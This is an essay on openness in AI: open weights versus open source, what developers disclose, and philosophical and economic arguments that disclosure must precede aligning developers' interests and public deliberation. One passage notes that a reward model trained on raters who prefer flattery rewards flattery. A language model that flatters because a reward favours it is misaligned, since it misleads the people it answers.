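# Open access to knowledge about AI as a condition for aligning interests and for moral deliberation

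## What can be open about an AI system

Open access to knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside the company or laboratory behind a system can find out who built it, why, from what materials and with what results. People want this for different reasons. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorts supporters of open models into investors with companies to protect, scientists who want faster progress, people who fear the concentration of power, and people who hold that nobody should control so powerful a technology. Another argument is that stakeholders need to know who made a system, for what aims, and with which algorithms and data before they can align the makers' interests with their own or reason together about whether the system is acceptable. Stakeholders here are all the people the system affects, whether or not they build, buy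 or use it.

### The parts a developer can disclose

A developer can be open about an AI model and secretive about the system built around it, or the reverse. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems (2026)* defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus an interface for inputs and outputs and any other components around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains one of OpenAI's GPT models. An outsider might want to know about any of the following aspects of a model or system.

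- Ownership and aims: who pays for the system and controls it, and what they want from it.
- Training data: the texts, images, recordings or records from which the model learns.
- Training code: the software that selects and cleans the data and then runs the training, including all its settings.
- Architecture: the layout of the model's calculation, such as the number and kind of its layers.
- Weights: the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves.
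- System prompt: instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message, for instance to avoid a subject or keep to a certain tone.
- Model specification: the developer's written statement of how its model should behave, which some developers call a constitution.
- Test results: what the developer found when it measured the model's abilities, errors and dangers.
- Research methods: the techniques for building models, which outlast any one system and which rivals can copy.

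All of this together is AI knowledge, but some parts are much harder to learn from than others. Anyone can read a system prompt, which may be a few pages long, though the developer can rewrite it in an afternoon. A downloaded copy of the weights doesn't change, but it is a vast list of numbers, and learning anything from it takes expertise and equipment.

### Why open weights are not open source

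An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the data and the training code. People often call such models open source, a term borrowed from conventional software. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) recount in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that computer users in the 1950s had direct access to source code, the text that programmers write, and worked on it together. After companies closed their code, the free software movement of the 1980s defended everyone's freedom to run, study, modify and share software. The label "open source" came later and described much the same practices with less of the politics, which made it easier for industry to accept. For a conventional program, source code under a suitable licence is enough for all four freedoms. A model has no single equivalent, because its weights are produced from both code and data,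 and having the weights does not give someone access to either.

The Open Source Initiative (2024), a non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. The definition requires that anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release the parameters (including the weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

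How much data the developer must share depends on what the law allows. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four classes of data. The developer must share data that others may freely copy and pass on. It must say where to find data that people can only view in public and data that is on sale. It may withhold data that nobody may pass on, such as patients' records, if it describes the data closely enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

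That last allowance has drawn the most criticism. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some critics regard data as the real source code of a model, since the weights encode the data's statistical properties. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to the small niche where all data is free to share. The reply is good on modifying a model but weaker on studying one, and the organisation itself grants that training data is important for study. If a rejected job applicant suspects that a screening model learned from prejudiced decisions, a description of the data may or may not show whether the applicant is right.

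By 2026 open weights had become a political subject in the United States, with many businesses campaigning for them. That September, the Open Source Initiative's statement *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reminded policymakers what weights leave out. With the weights, a user can run a model on local hardware, choose who hosts it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the user's own data. But the user cannot fully inspect why the model produces a given output. The statement illustrates the difference with Olmo, a language model from the non-profit institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They could do so because Ai2 had released the full dataset and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at stages during training.

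The statement overstates the contrast, because some open-weight developers share more than weights. Smith and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training methods along with the weights of its R1 model, but not the training data. Lambert considers Nvidia's Nemotron models more open, because Nvidia released much of their data. Openness is therefore a matter of degree, but very few prominent models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and T5 met it, while Grok, Mixtral and Meta's Llama 2 did not.

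Licences also differ in how much they permit. DeepSeek uses a permissive one, but according to Lambert, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, requires a separate agreement from businesses with more than $20 million in revenue that sell access to its Kimi K3. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely. Critics call it "open-washing" when a company advertises a model as open but withholds what others would need to scrutinise or reuse it.

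An outsider can see and do the following at three levels of access. "Chat access" here includes any service that keeps the model on the developer's machines, and "fully open" means open source as the Open Source Initiative defines it.

| | Chat access only | Open weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put questions to the model | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes, in private | Yes, in private |
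| Examine the weights and the calculation inside | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run it on one's own machines | No | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Fine-tune it | Only if the developer offers this | Yes | Yes |
| Read the training code | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Examine the training data | No | Rarely | Yes where the law allows; otherwise a detailed description |
| Build an equivalent model from scratch | No | No | In principle, with enough money and chips |
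| Learn the owner's aims and internal test results | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes |

The entries about hardware and money are large qualifications. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's strongest open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the file is 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Only a few organisations can train a comparable model, and Paris and colleagues conclude that publishing code and knowledge does not by itself spread the capability.

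The bottom row matters more to stakeholders. A model can fully meet the open-source definition without its developer explaining who finances it, what they hope to gain, or what went wrong in testing.

### From open publication to secrecy and back

AI researchers long published their work routinely, and companies released important tools for free, including the programming frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. OpenAI promised openness when it was founded in 2015, but in 2019 it withheld its language model GPT-2 for some months, citing the danger of malicious use, and it never released the weights of the next model, GPT-3. Other developers continued to share their work. In 2022 Meta released a model named OPT with its training logbook, and a large volunteer collaboration released BLOOM with its weights, data and code. The clearest break from this openness came in March 2023, when OpenAI published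 the *GPT-4 Technical Report (2023)*. The report described GPT-4's abilities and limitations but gave no details of its size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. OpenAI did say that it planned to give more details to some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those reasons against the scientific value of transparency.

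Strong models with public weights soon reappeared, at first mainly from Meta, whose Llama series began in February 2023 and reached 405 billion parameters in July 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in written steps before it answers, and Chinese companies have dominated the field since. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed within months, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, that August. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared as a paid service on 23 October. Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

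### How far open weights trail closed models

Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He took each open-weight model's score on a second Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and found the first day on which a closed model had reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a stronger open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

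Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index. For cybersecurity, Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One plausible reason is that developers can prepare for public questions, which would inflate open models' scores on those tests. The measures also differ on when open models came closest. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was at the release of DeepSeek-R1, but by Raschka's count R1 was 130 days behind and Llama 3.1, released half a year earlier, was only 71 days behind. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with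 models they kept private, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer than three months.

A small gap in capability between open and closed models helps researchers, who can study the internals of a model nearly as capable as the ones most people use. It helps individual stakeholders less, because someone denied a loan by a closed system learns little about that decision from the weights of a different model, however similar the two models' scores.

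### Aligned with whom

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a model to do what its developer or operator intends. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this direct alignment and contrast it with social alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with society's and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

Two of their examples show how these can differ. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and removes race from the data to avoid racial bias. The program's decisions are still biased because it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted does not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It works, and when he discovers that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, he leaves it running. Better engineering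 would have helped Ted, but it would not reduce the polarisation, because Mark's system already does what he wants.

Mark's case lacks alignment of interests, a state in which the people who control a system have reason to make it serve those it affects. A fine might supply the reason, as might customers ready to leave. Economists study a similar difficulty called the principal-agent problem. A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an agent is meant to act, and the problem arises when the agent knows something relevant that the principal cannot see or check, which is an information asymmetry. Korinek and Balwit apply these terms to an operator and its AI system, and also allow that the principal might be society at large. The terms also fit the public as principal and a developer as agent, although the public never hired the developer. Mark's users cannot object to an internal test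 result that only Mark has read, and publishing the system's weights would not oblige him to disclose it.

Moral deliberation is the exchange of reasons, open to examination by others, about what ought to be done. It differs from bargaining, where each side presses for what it wants, and from an opinion poll, which counts views without the reasons for them. Mark's users might force a change by threatening to leave, yet never settle whether some polarisation is acceptable in exchange for a service they enjoy. To deliberate about that, they would need to know roughly how large the effect is, what causes it, and what Mark would have to give up to reduce it.

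## The argument that disclosure must come before alignment

Mark's users have two complaints. They cannot make him run the network in their interest, and they cannot judge whether he ought to run it differently, because he keeps the relevant facts to himself. The claim that disclosure must come before alignment answers both complaints, but it needs different premises for each. The strand about interests runs like this:

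1. The people who control an AI system can sometimes gain by using it against the interests of those it affects.
2. They will reliably serve those people only if doing otherwise costs them more than it earns.
3. Nobody can attach that cost to bad conduct without a way of telling bad conduct from good.
4. Outsiders cannot tell them apart until they know who built the system, for what aims, and with which algorithms and data.
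5. Therefore outsiders need this knowledge before the makers' interests can align with theirs.

The strand about deliberation starts from what people owe one another:

6. The people a system affects should settle whether it is acceptable by exchanging reasons that others can examine.
7. They cannot examine the reasons for a system without knowing what it is for, roughly how it works and who answers for it.
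8. The makers hold this knowledge, and nobody else gets it unless the makers disclose it.
9. Therefore disclosure must come before moral deliberation.

Premises 4 and 8 are the easiest to doubt. Outsiders might catch misconduct by watching what a system does to people, without seeing its algorithm. They might also learn about a system from a leak, a journalist or their own experiments, with no help from its makers.

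### What a principal cannot see

The part of the argument about interests relies on the principal-agent model. For example, a homeowner (the principal) wants the best price, while the estate agent selling the home may prefer a quick sale and knows the market better. LaCroix's *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) uses this case, among others, to argue that the real source of the problem is the principal's ignorance, more than any conflict of aims.

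The argument relies on a result in economic theory. If the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that rewards only the conduct the principal wants, and the agent will comply even if their aims conflict. Conflicting aims are therefore not enough to cause a principal-agent problem, and the problem can also arise without them. Suppose one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. The players want the same thing, but they will usually fail. LaCroix concludes that these problems are fundamentally about information, but grants that the result holds in an idealised model and may not apply to real dealings.

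Information can be lacking in three ways. Take a hospital that buys a system to recommend tests and treatments.

- Hidden information: before the sale, the vendor knows how badly the system performs on elderly patients, and the hospital does not.
- Hidden action: after the sale, the vendor adjusts the system to recommend more of the tests that bring in money, and the hospital cannot see the change.
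- Non-verifiability: the hospital and the vendor both know that the system recommends needless tests, but the hospital cannot prove it to a court or a regulator.

Each problem has its own remedy. Trials before purchase would expose the poor performance, and monitoring would expose the adjustment. To win in court, the hospital needs evidence that a third party will accept, and a vendor's published description of its own system may not qualify.

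The economists' result also depends on who writes the contract. A principal with full information controls the agent because it sets the terms and can enforce them. The hospital might be in that position, but its patients have no contract with the vendor, so they couldn't change the terms even if they learned everything about the system.

LaCroix gives information a smaller role in a later paper, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which treats the AI system as the agent and describes three "axes" along which it can be misaligned. On the objectives axis, the measure the system optimises differs from what its principals really want. On the information axis, the principals cannot observe or verify what the system does. On the principals axis, the system serves some people at the expense of others.

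Predictive policing can go wrong on all three. The police want less crime, but nobody can measure future crime directly, so developers train the system on past arrests. Those arrests partly reflect where officers patrolled, so the system sends more officers to neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily. The extra patrols lead to more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. Residents of these neighbourhoods have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it.

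LaCroix describes such secrecy as a form of power. Developers, companies and regulators can see design choices and data, while most people affected by a system have neither this information nor any means of redress. Audits, transparency rules and duties to report incidents would help on the information axis. But progress on that axis doesn't guarantee progress on the other two, and LaCroix notes that a fully transparent system may still favour one group over another.

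The three axes therefore support disclosure but do not show that it must come first. Residents who won seats on a police oversight board might gain power first and then use it to demand information. The framework also does not measure how much harm comes from secrecy and how much from badly chosen objectives or unequal power.

### A vendor that can serve patients or billing

A small calculation shows how information and power combine. Suppose the hospital's vendor earns 3 (in millions of dollars a year, say) if it tunes its system to serve patients, and 5 if it tunes the system to increase billing. If it chooses billing, outsiders find out with probability *d*, and the vendor then pays a penalty *F*, such as a fine or the value of lost contracts. On average, choosing billing earns it 5 − *dF*. A vendor that cares only about money will serve patients only if

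5 − *dF* < 3, which means *dF* > 2.

The chance of discovery that this requires depends on the penalty.

| Penalty *F* | Chance of discovery *d* needed for the vendor to serve patients |
|---|---|
| 0 | No chance of discovery is enough |
| 2 | Not even certain discovery is enough, since both choices then earn 3 |
| 4 | More than 1/2 |
| 10 | More than 1/5 |
| 40 | More than 1/20 |

Disclosure achieves nothing without a penalty, because the vendor could publish its code, its data and a frank memo about billing and still earn 5. A penalty also has no effect if nobody ever finds out what the vendor did. The people who want the vendor to change therefore need both knowledge and leverage, though more of one can partly make up for less of the other.

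The calculation is the same whoever finds out, provided that the penalty follows. Suppose that *F* is 4 and that an auditor with confidential access would catch the vendor 60 per cent of the time. Choosing billing then earns 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 on average, which is less than 3, so the vendor serves patients even though the public has seen nothing. Publication could have the same effect if enough people read the material, but it does not raise *d* if nobody does. If each reader had an independent 5 per cent chance of spotting the problem, it would take 14 readers to push the chance of discovery above one half.

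Disclosure must also let outsiders tell guilty vendors from innocent ones. Suppose there is a probability *e* that critics wrongly accuse a vendor that serves patients, and that the accusation brings the same penalty. Serving patients now earns 3 − *eF*, and the condition becomes (*d* − *e*)*F* > 2. If critics catch 70 per cent of guilty vendors but also accuse 30 per cent of innocent ones, a penalty of 4 is too small, because 0.4 × 4 is 1.6. Disclosures that outsiders misread can therefore weaken the incentive to behave well. A vendor's statement that it puts patients first has no effect, because a guilty vendor would publish the same statement.

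So the model supports verifiability backed by leverage, but does not by itself support open source. The training code might show that the vendor rewarded the system for profitable recommendations, but so might the vendor's instructions to its engineers, or a comparison of the hospital's own records with medical guidelines. Advocates of full release have to show that it makes discovery more likely than these kinds of evidence do, which are easier to obtain, or that it has some other merit.

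### Publicity, from Kant to algorithms

One such merit might be that people are entitled to know how others exercise power over them, whether or not the knowledge changes anyone's incentives. Philosophers call this idea publicity. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political conduct, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. A vendor whose maxim is "increase billing while assuring hospitals that patients come first" fails the test because the plan would stop working once hospitals learned of it.

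Kant's test requires less openness than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the test is hypothetical, so an action may stay secret if its maxim could withstand publicity before an ideal, rational public. Police who plan a raid on the mafia cannot announce the date, but they can publicly defend the general principle of surprise raids. By the same reasoning, a bank could keep its fraud-detection rules secret if it could openly defend doing so. The test is also only negative, so a maxim that passes may still be wrong. A sufficiently powerful despot could announce a brutal policy and carry it out anyway, because nobody could resist.

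Not every moral philosopher accepts that moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that an act might be right only if it stayed secret, such as a justified lie that would weaken the general habit of honesty if people knew of it. He added that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) defends the publicity requirement against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. Sidgwick's view appeals to people who trust an enlightened few to decide well, but it offers little to a patient who cannot check whether those few are enlightened.

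John Rawls, the American political philosopher, went further than Kant, holding that principles of justice should work as public rules, which everyone knows and knows that others know. The rules must be clear enough for people to tell what they require, and people must be able to verify whether others comply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this verification can be collective. People can know roughly how much litter their neighbours drop without watching each neighbour. For a hospital system, the equivalent might be publishing error rates for different groups of patients without describing any individual's treatment.

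The encyclopedia gives three reasons for wanting such rules. People cannot freely endorse constraints they do not understand. They cannot enjoy the fellowship of maintaining fair institutions together if they cannot see one another's contributions, much as players in an orchestra need to hear each other. And institutions last longer when people can see that they are just. But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying his condition to a company's software requires further argument.

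The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas required the test to be carried out in actual discussion rather than imagined. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where all may take part, anyone may question any assertion, and the only pressure comes from the better argument. A patient who is told that a system "improves efficiency" cannot question that assertion without knowing what the vendor measured and for whose benefit. A developer also fails to meet the condition if it imagines what patients would say and answers for them.

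*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) applies these ideas to automated decisions. In Binns's account, a bank is accountable to a loan applicant if it must justify its decision and may face a sanction when the applicant finds the justification inadequate. But the two may disagree about what counts as adequate. The bank might cite its model's record of accurate predictions, while the applicant rejects predictions based only on correlation. Always applying the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while always applying the applicant's would let one person block a system that is accurate and fair.

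Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that people should justify power over one another by principles that all reasonable people could accept. This requirement applies to the people subject to a decision as well as to those who make it. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system removes that advantage. Those tenants cannot appeal to their religion as a reason to get it back. Under the same requirement, the bank must disclose the origin of its data, its error rates and the reasons for its cut-off score.

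Rawls's condition needs a further argument, which Lazar (2022) supplies in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. Lazar observes that companies and public agencies use AI to govern, that is, to set and enforce the norms by which institutions run. Platforms use it to police speech, and courts use it when deciding whom to detain before trial. Those who govern must follow proper procedures and have the right to govern. In a democracy, that right comes from the people, who cannot meaningfully grant it or take it back unless they can tell how those in power are using it.

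To show that secrecy can destroy authority altogether, Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Since the constable cannot prove the appointment, and nobody else can confirm it, Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. On this view disclosure is part of what makes power legitimate, so neither an auditor nor good luck could replace it.

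What Lazar wants disclosed is quite specific. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out

- which rules the system applies, and whether anyone changed them to suit the software;
- which data it learned from, and whether that data is proper evidence for the decision;
- whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result;
- which people made the choices behind it, and who authorised them.

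In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. Nobody had to trace a calculation through a neural network to discover this. Lazar holds that, for legitimacy, it is usually enough to explain the decision system as a whole and to be able to explain a particular decision when someone asks, without detailed technical explanations of complex models.

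This argument requires wider disclosure than the vendor example does, because Lazar holds that the explanation is owed to the political community. A confidential auditor could keep the vendor honest but could not, on this view, make its power legitimate while the public stayed ignorant. But the argument covers only high-stakes power used to govern, and it requires the disclosure of rules, evidence and names. Releasing a model's weights would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a government agency to meet that requirement.

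### The values inside alignment research

The same concern applies to research on aligning AI with human wishes. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that values shape this research more than they shape most sciences. A finding that a training method makes a model "more aligned" combines a measurement with a judgement about which behaviour is desirable. Mistakes can also have serious consequences, since a company may release a model because researchers called it aligned.

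In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Researchers often let paid raters decide which answers are helpful and harmless. But the most helpful answers might be long, nuanced and tiring to read, and raters might mark them down. Someone who understands helpfulness that way could conclude that the same experiment had failed.

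Dung reports that the abstracts of the experimental papers used as examples never identify an assumption as ethical. The sample is small, and Dung accepts that only a comprehensive review could establish how common the omission is. As a remedy, Dung proposes value transparency, which requires researchers to know which value judgements they have made, communicate them to the right audience, and put them in a form that audience can use. Releasing code and weights would achieve little of this, because the important judgement was to let raters define helpfulness. Dung does not think transparency is sufficient, because disclosing bad values does not improve them, and so also wants outsiders to scrutinise those values, for example through citizens' panels.

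*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) extends the idea from researchers to institutions. According to the paper, most work on transparency is informational, about topics such as algorithms, data sources and safety evaluations. Other work is material, about infrastructure and environmental effects. The paper adds structural transparency, which means identifying the values at work around a system and showing how people resolve conflicts between them. In the hospital, patients would learn that the vendor had weighed revenue against avoiding needless tests, and which it had put first.

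### Three strengths of the claim

"Disclosure must come before alignment" can mean that disclosure is strictly necessary for alignment, necessary in practice, or only helpful. Much confusion comes from arguing that disclosure helps and then concluding that it is strictly necessary.

A single conceivable case of alignment without disclosure would refute the claim that disclosure is strictly necessary. For the alignment of interests, such cases are easy to find. If the vendor had earned 6 from serving patients, it would have served them even in complete secrecy. A vendor with a conscience might have done so for 3. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes the general point that an opaque system could in principle be reliable, fair and trusted. People could even contest its results by having a human or a second program check them.

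For deliberation, a counterexample would be a group of people who properly weigh the reasons for and against a system while knowing nothing relevant about it. That is close to a contradiction, so some relevant knowledge seems strictly necessary. But the people deliberating need only some of the relevant facts, which could come from a journalist as well as from the maker and need not be available to everybody.

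Vaassen also argues that opacity reduces people's autonomy, however well a system works. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to people to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes, which leaves them unable to plan around it. For example, a job applicant who never learns that weak references led to a rejection cannot fix them before applying elsewhere. The remedy is to tell applicants which factors matter and how changing them would change the result. Applicants do not need the code, which might make the useful facts harder to find.

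The claim that disclosure is necessary in practice means that, with companies, markets and laws as they are, nothing else reliably achieves the same result. Refuting it would take a real and lasting class of systems whose makers served the people affected even though nobody outside could check. Such a case is hard to document, because showing that those people fared well requires measuring how they fared, which is already a kind of checking. The claim is therefore fairly secure if disclosure means giving evidence about results to someone with leverage over the makers, but much less secure if it means public access to algorithms and data, since an auditor or a well-run trial might be enough.

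The weakest claim is that disclosure helps, meaning that it makes good conduct or good deliberation more likely. A fair comparison of similar systems with and without some kind of disclosure could refute this if people fared no better under the disclosed systems, or fared worse because the makers had learned to look good on whatever they had to publish. The effect may differ between disclosing training data, test results and the names of investors, so each needs its own evidence. Showing that disclosure helps would not show that it must come before alignment.

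### Medicines, trust and the limits of seeing

People take medicines and board aircraft that they cannot inspect, and few feel wronged. Vaassen cites the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that common treatments often work in ways that patients, doctors and researchers do not fully understand. Most people would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain.

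Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages that AI often lacks: trials show whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. By contrast, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that the defendant would be arrested again if released, nobody can learn whether the prediction was right. Aviation has advantages similar to medicine's, since crashes are hard to hide, pilots share the danger with their passengers, and regulators examine designs that passengers never see.

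The reply works, but it weakens the original argument. Patients can rely on a drug that nobody fully understands because the trial results are good. Evidence about results is therefore sometimes enough, and premise 4 is too strong in requiring disclosure of the algorithm in every case. The hospital could likewise test its system by using it on only some wards and comparing how patients fared. Such a trial would reveal harm, but not whether greed or incompetence had caused it.

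A related complaint, from John Zerilli and colleagues, is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, since human judges and committees are opaque too and nobody asks what happened in their brains. But judges and committees can explain their decisions without that information. A hiring committee can say that an applicant lacked experience, and a court can state the evidence and the rule it applied. Lazar and Vaassen both ask for explanations at about this level, and would ask the same of a human decision-maker.

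The philosopher Onora O'Neill raises a different challenge, doubting that transparency produces trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) observes that British institutions had faced two decades of growing audits, targets and published league tables, while reports of public mistrust had multiplied. Some of these measures distorted the work they measured. Schools had reason to choose the easiest examinations, and hospitals had reason to favour whichever procedures shortened waiting lists fastest. More checking cannot remove the need for trust, because somebody has to trust the checkers. In *Trust and Transparency*, a lecture from the same series, O'Neill argues that openness destroys secrecy but may not limit deception.

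The polls are weak evidence that transparency fails. Mistrust and auditing might have grown together for unrelated reasons, and O'Neill doubts that trust had fallen, since people who told pollsters that they mistrusted hospitals still complained when their operations were late. The argument for disclosure also does not depend on raising trust, because patients should trust a vendor less if disclosure shows that it puts billing first.

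O'Neill's warning about distortion still applies. A vendor that has to publish its average number of tests per patient may lower that number by skipping tests that patients need. In terms of the earlier calculation, disclosure then leads the vendor to a third choice, which only appears to serve patients. The problem of trusting the checkers also remains, because an auditor whom the vendor pays is another agent whose actions are partly hidden. The public needs some way to check the auditor, even if it never sees what the auditor sees.

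Publicity can also harm deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research on central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found that experts voice less dissent when the minutes of their meetings become public. People may also be reluctant to change their minds after taking a position in front of an audience. These effects count against broadcasting every discussion, but they don't weaken the case for giving the participants the facts. The political theorist Jon Elster recommends that the writers of a constitution combine private committees with public debates, so that they can think freely but still have to defend the result.

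The communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether seeing a system amounts to knowing it. They argue that people can look inside a system without understanding it, that organisations can hide important facts among many unimportant ones, and that transparency achieves little when those who see a problem have no power to act. Large language models make the difficulty worse. Lazar notes that OpenAI published a 100-page technical paper on GPT-4 and a 60-page account of its risks, and that any given effect of the system could still come from its training data, several later stages of training or the filters around it. Publishing everything would have ended OpenAI's secrecy but left the system just as complicated.

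This objection is strong against the claim that disclosure is enough, but weaker against the claim that it is necessary, since people who are not allowed to examine a system are no better placed to understand it. The objection also matters less for some facts than for others. Binns remarks that it may be more important to know whether a search engine favours popular results or new ones than to know exactly how it finds them, and a company can state such a goal in a sentence. Binns also quotes Ananny and Crawford's suggestion that when nobody can explain a system, the question becomes whether it "should be built at all". A hospital whose vendor cannot say why the system recommends more scans for insured patients may decide on that basis to stop using it.

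## Knowing who built a system and for what aims

A company's aims shape its AI system through a series of decisions, including those made by investors, directors, engineers, hired raters and whoever edits the system prompt. The developer can publish its intentions at each step, but any step can also lead the system to serve a different aim.

### How an aim enters a system

For a chatbot, the main steps are these.

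| Step | Usually public | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and funders | Who controls the company | The terms that a private company agrees with investors |
| Company governance | Directors, committees, some policies | Who approved a particular decision |
| Model specification | The text, at a few companies | How far training followed it |
| Instructions to raters | Very little in recent years | The guidelines, and who the raters are |
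| Reward used in training | A general description of the method | The data behind it and the balance between competing goals |
| System prompt | The text, at a few companies | Most prompts, and most changes to them |

Knowing who owns a system helps outsiders decide which conflicts of interest to look for. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and also controls the social network X, where Grok answers people's questions in public. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI, according to Basenor's *Grok in August 2026* (2026). Anyone who knows this has a reason to check how Grok answers questions about Musk. But outsiders can't tell from the owner's name whether the owner interferes, or from a mission statement which aim the company puts first when the mission costs it money.

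Governance determines who can change a system and who has to approve the change. Even if a company describes its review committees in detail, a single employee may in practice be able to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, as happened at xAI. The description may also leave out a key decision, the choice of the model's objectives. Chalkidis (2025) notes in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documents, that Google names a team and a council that review Gemini 1.5 but does not clearly connect either to that choice.

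The model specification turns broad aims into rules about behaviour, such as when to refuse a request and whose instructions take priority. Some developers train on these rules directly. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model writes answers that follow a list of principles, and further training steers the chatbot towards such answers. The chatbot may still learn the rules imperfectly, and the developer may also train it towards an aim that the document leaves out.

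Developers usually use human raters' choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. The reward depends on what the raters chose, even if their guidelines asked for something else. If raters prefer flattery, a developer that wants honesty will still reward flattery. Evaluation can also follow different priorities from training. Outsiders know, only because OpenAI reported it, that raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

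The system prompt comes last, and a quick edit to it can affect every conversation, but there are other ways to add an aim late. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025) explains that Anthropic had located the part of the model that represented the bridge and amplified it. Anthropic announced the change, but reading the system prompt would not have revealed it.

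### What developers say about values and raters

Chalkidis read the public documentation of six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey covers ten questions about each family, including who chose the objectives, how the company selected its raters and whether it published their judgements. Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (information that meets the standards of open science).

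All six families have some version of the same three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. These come from a 2021 paper by researchers at Anthropic, who chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable". For half of the families, the documents do not say who decided that the objectives were appropriate. Chalkidis infers that the development team did so on the company's behalf. The documents also say little about which objective should prevail when two conflict.

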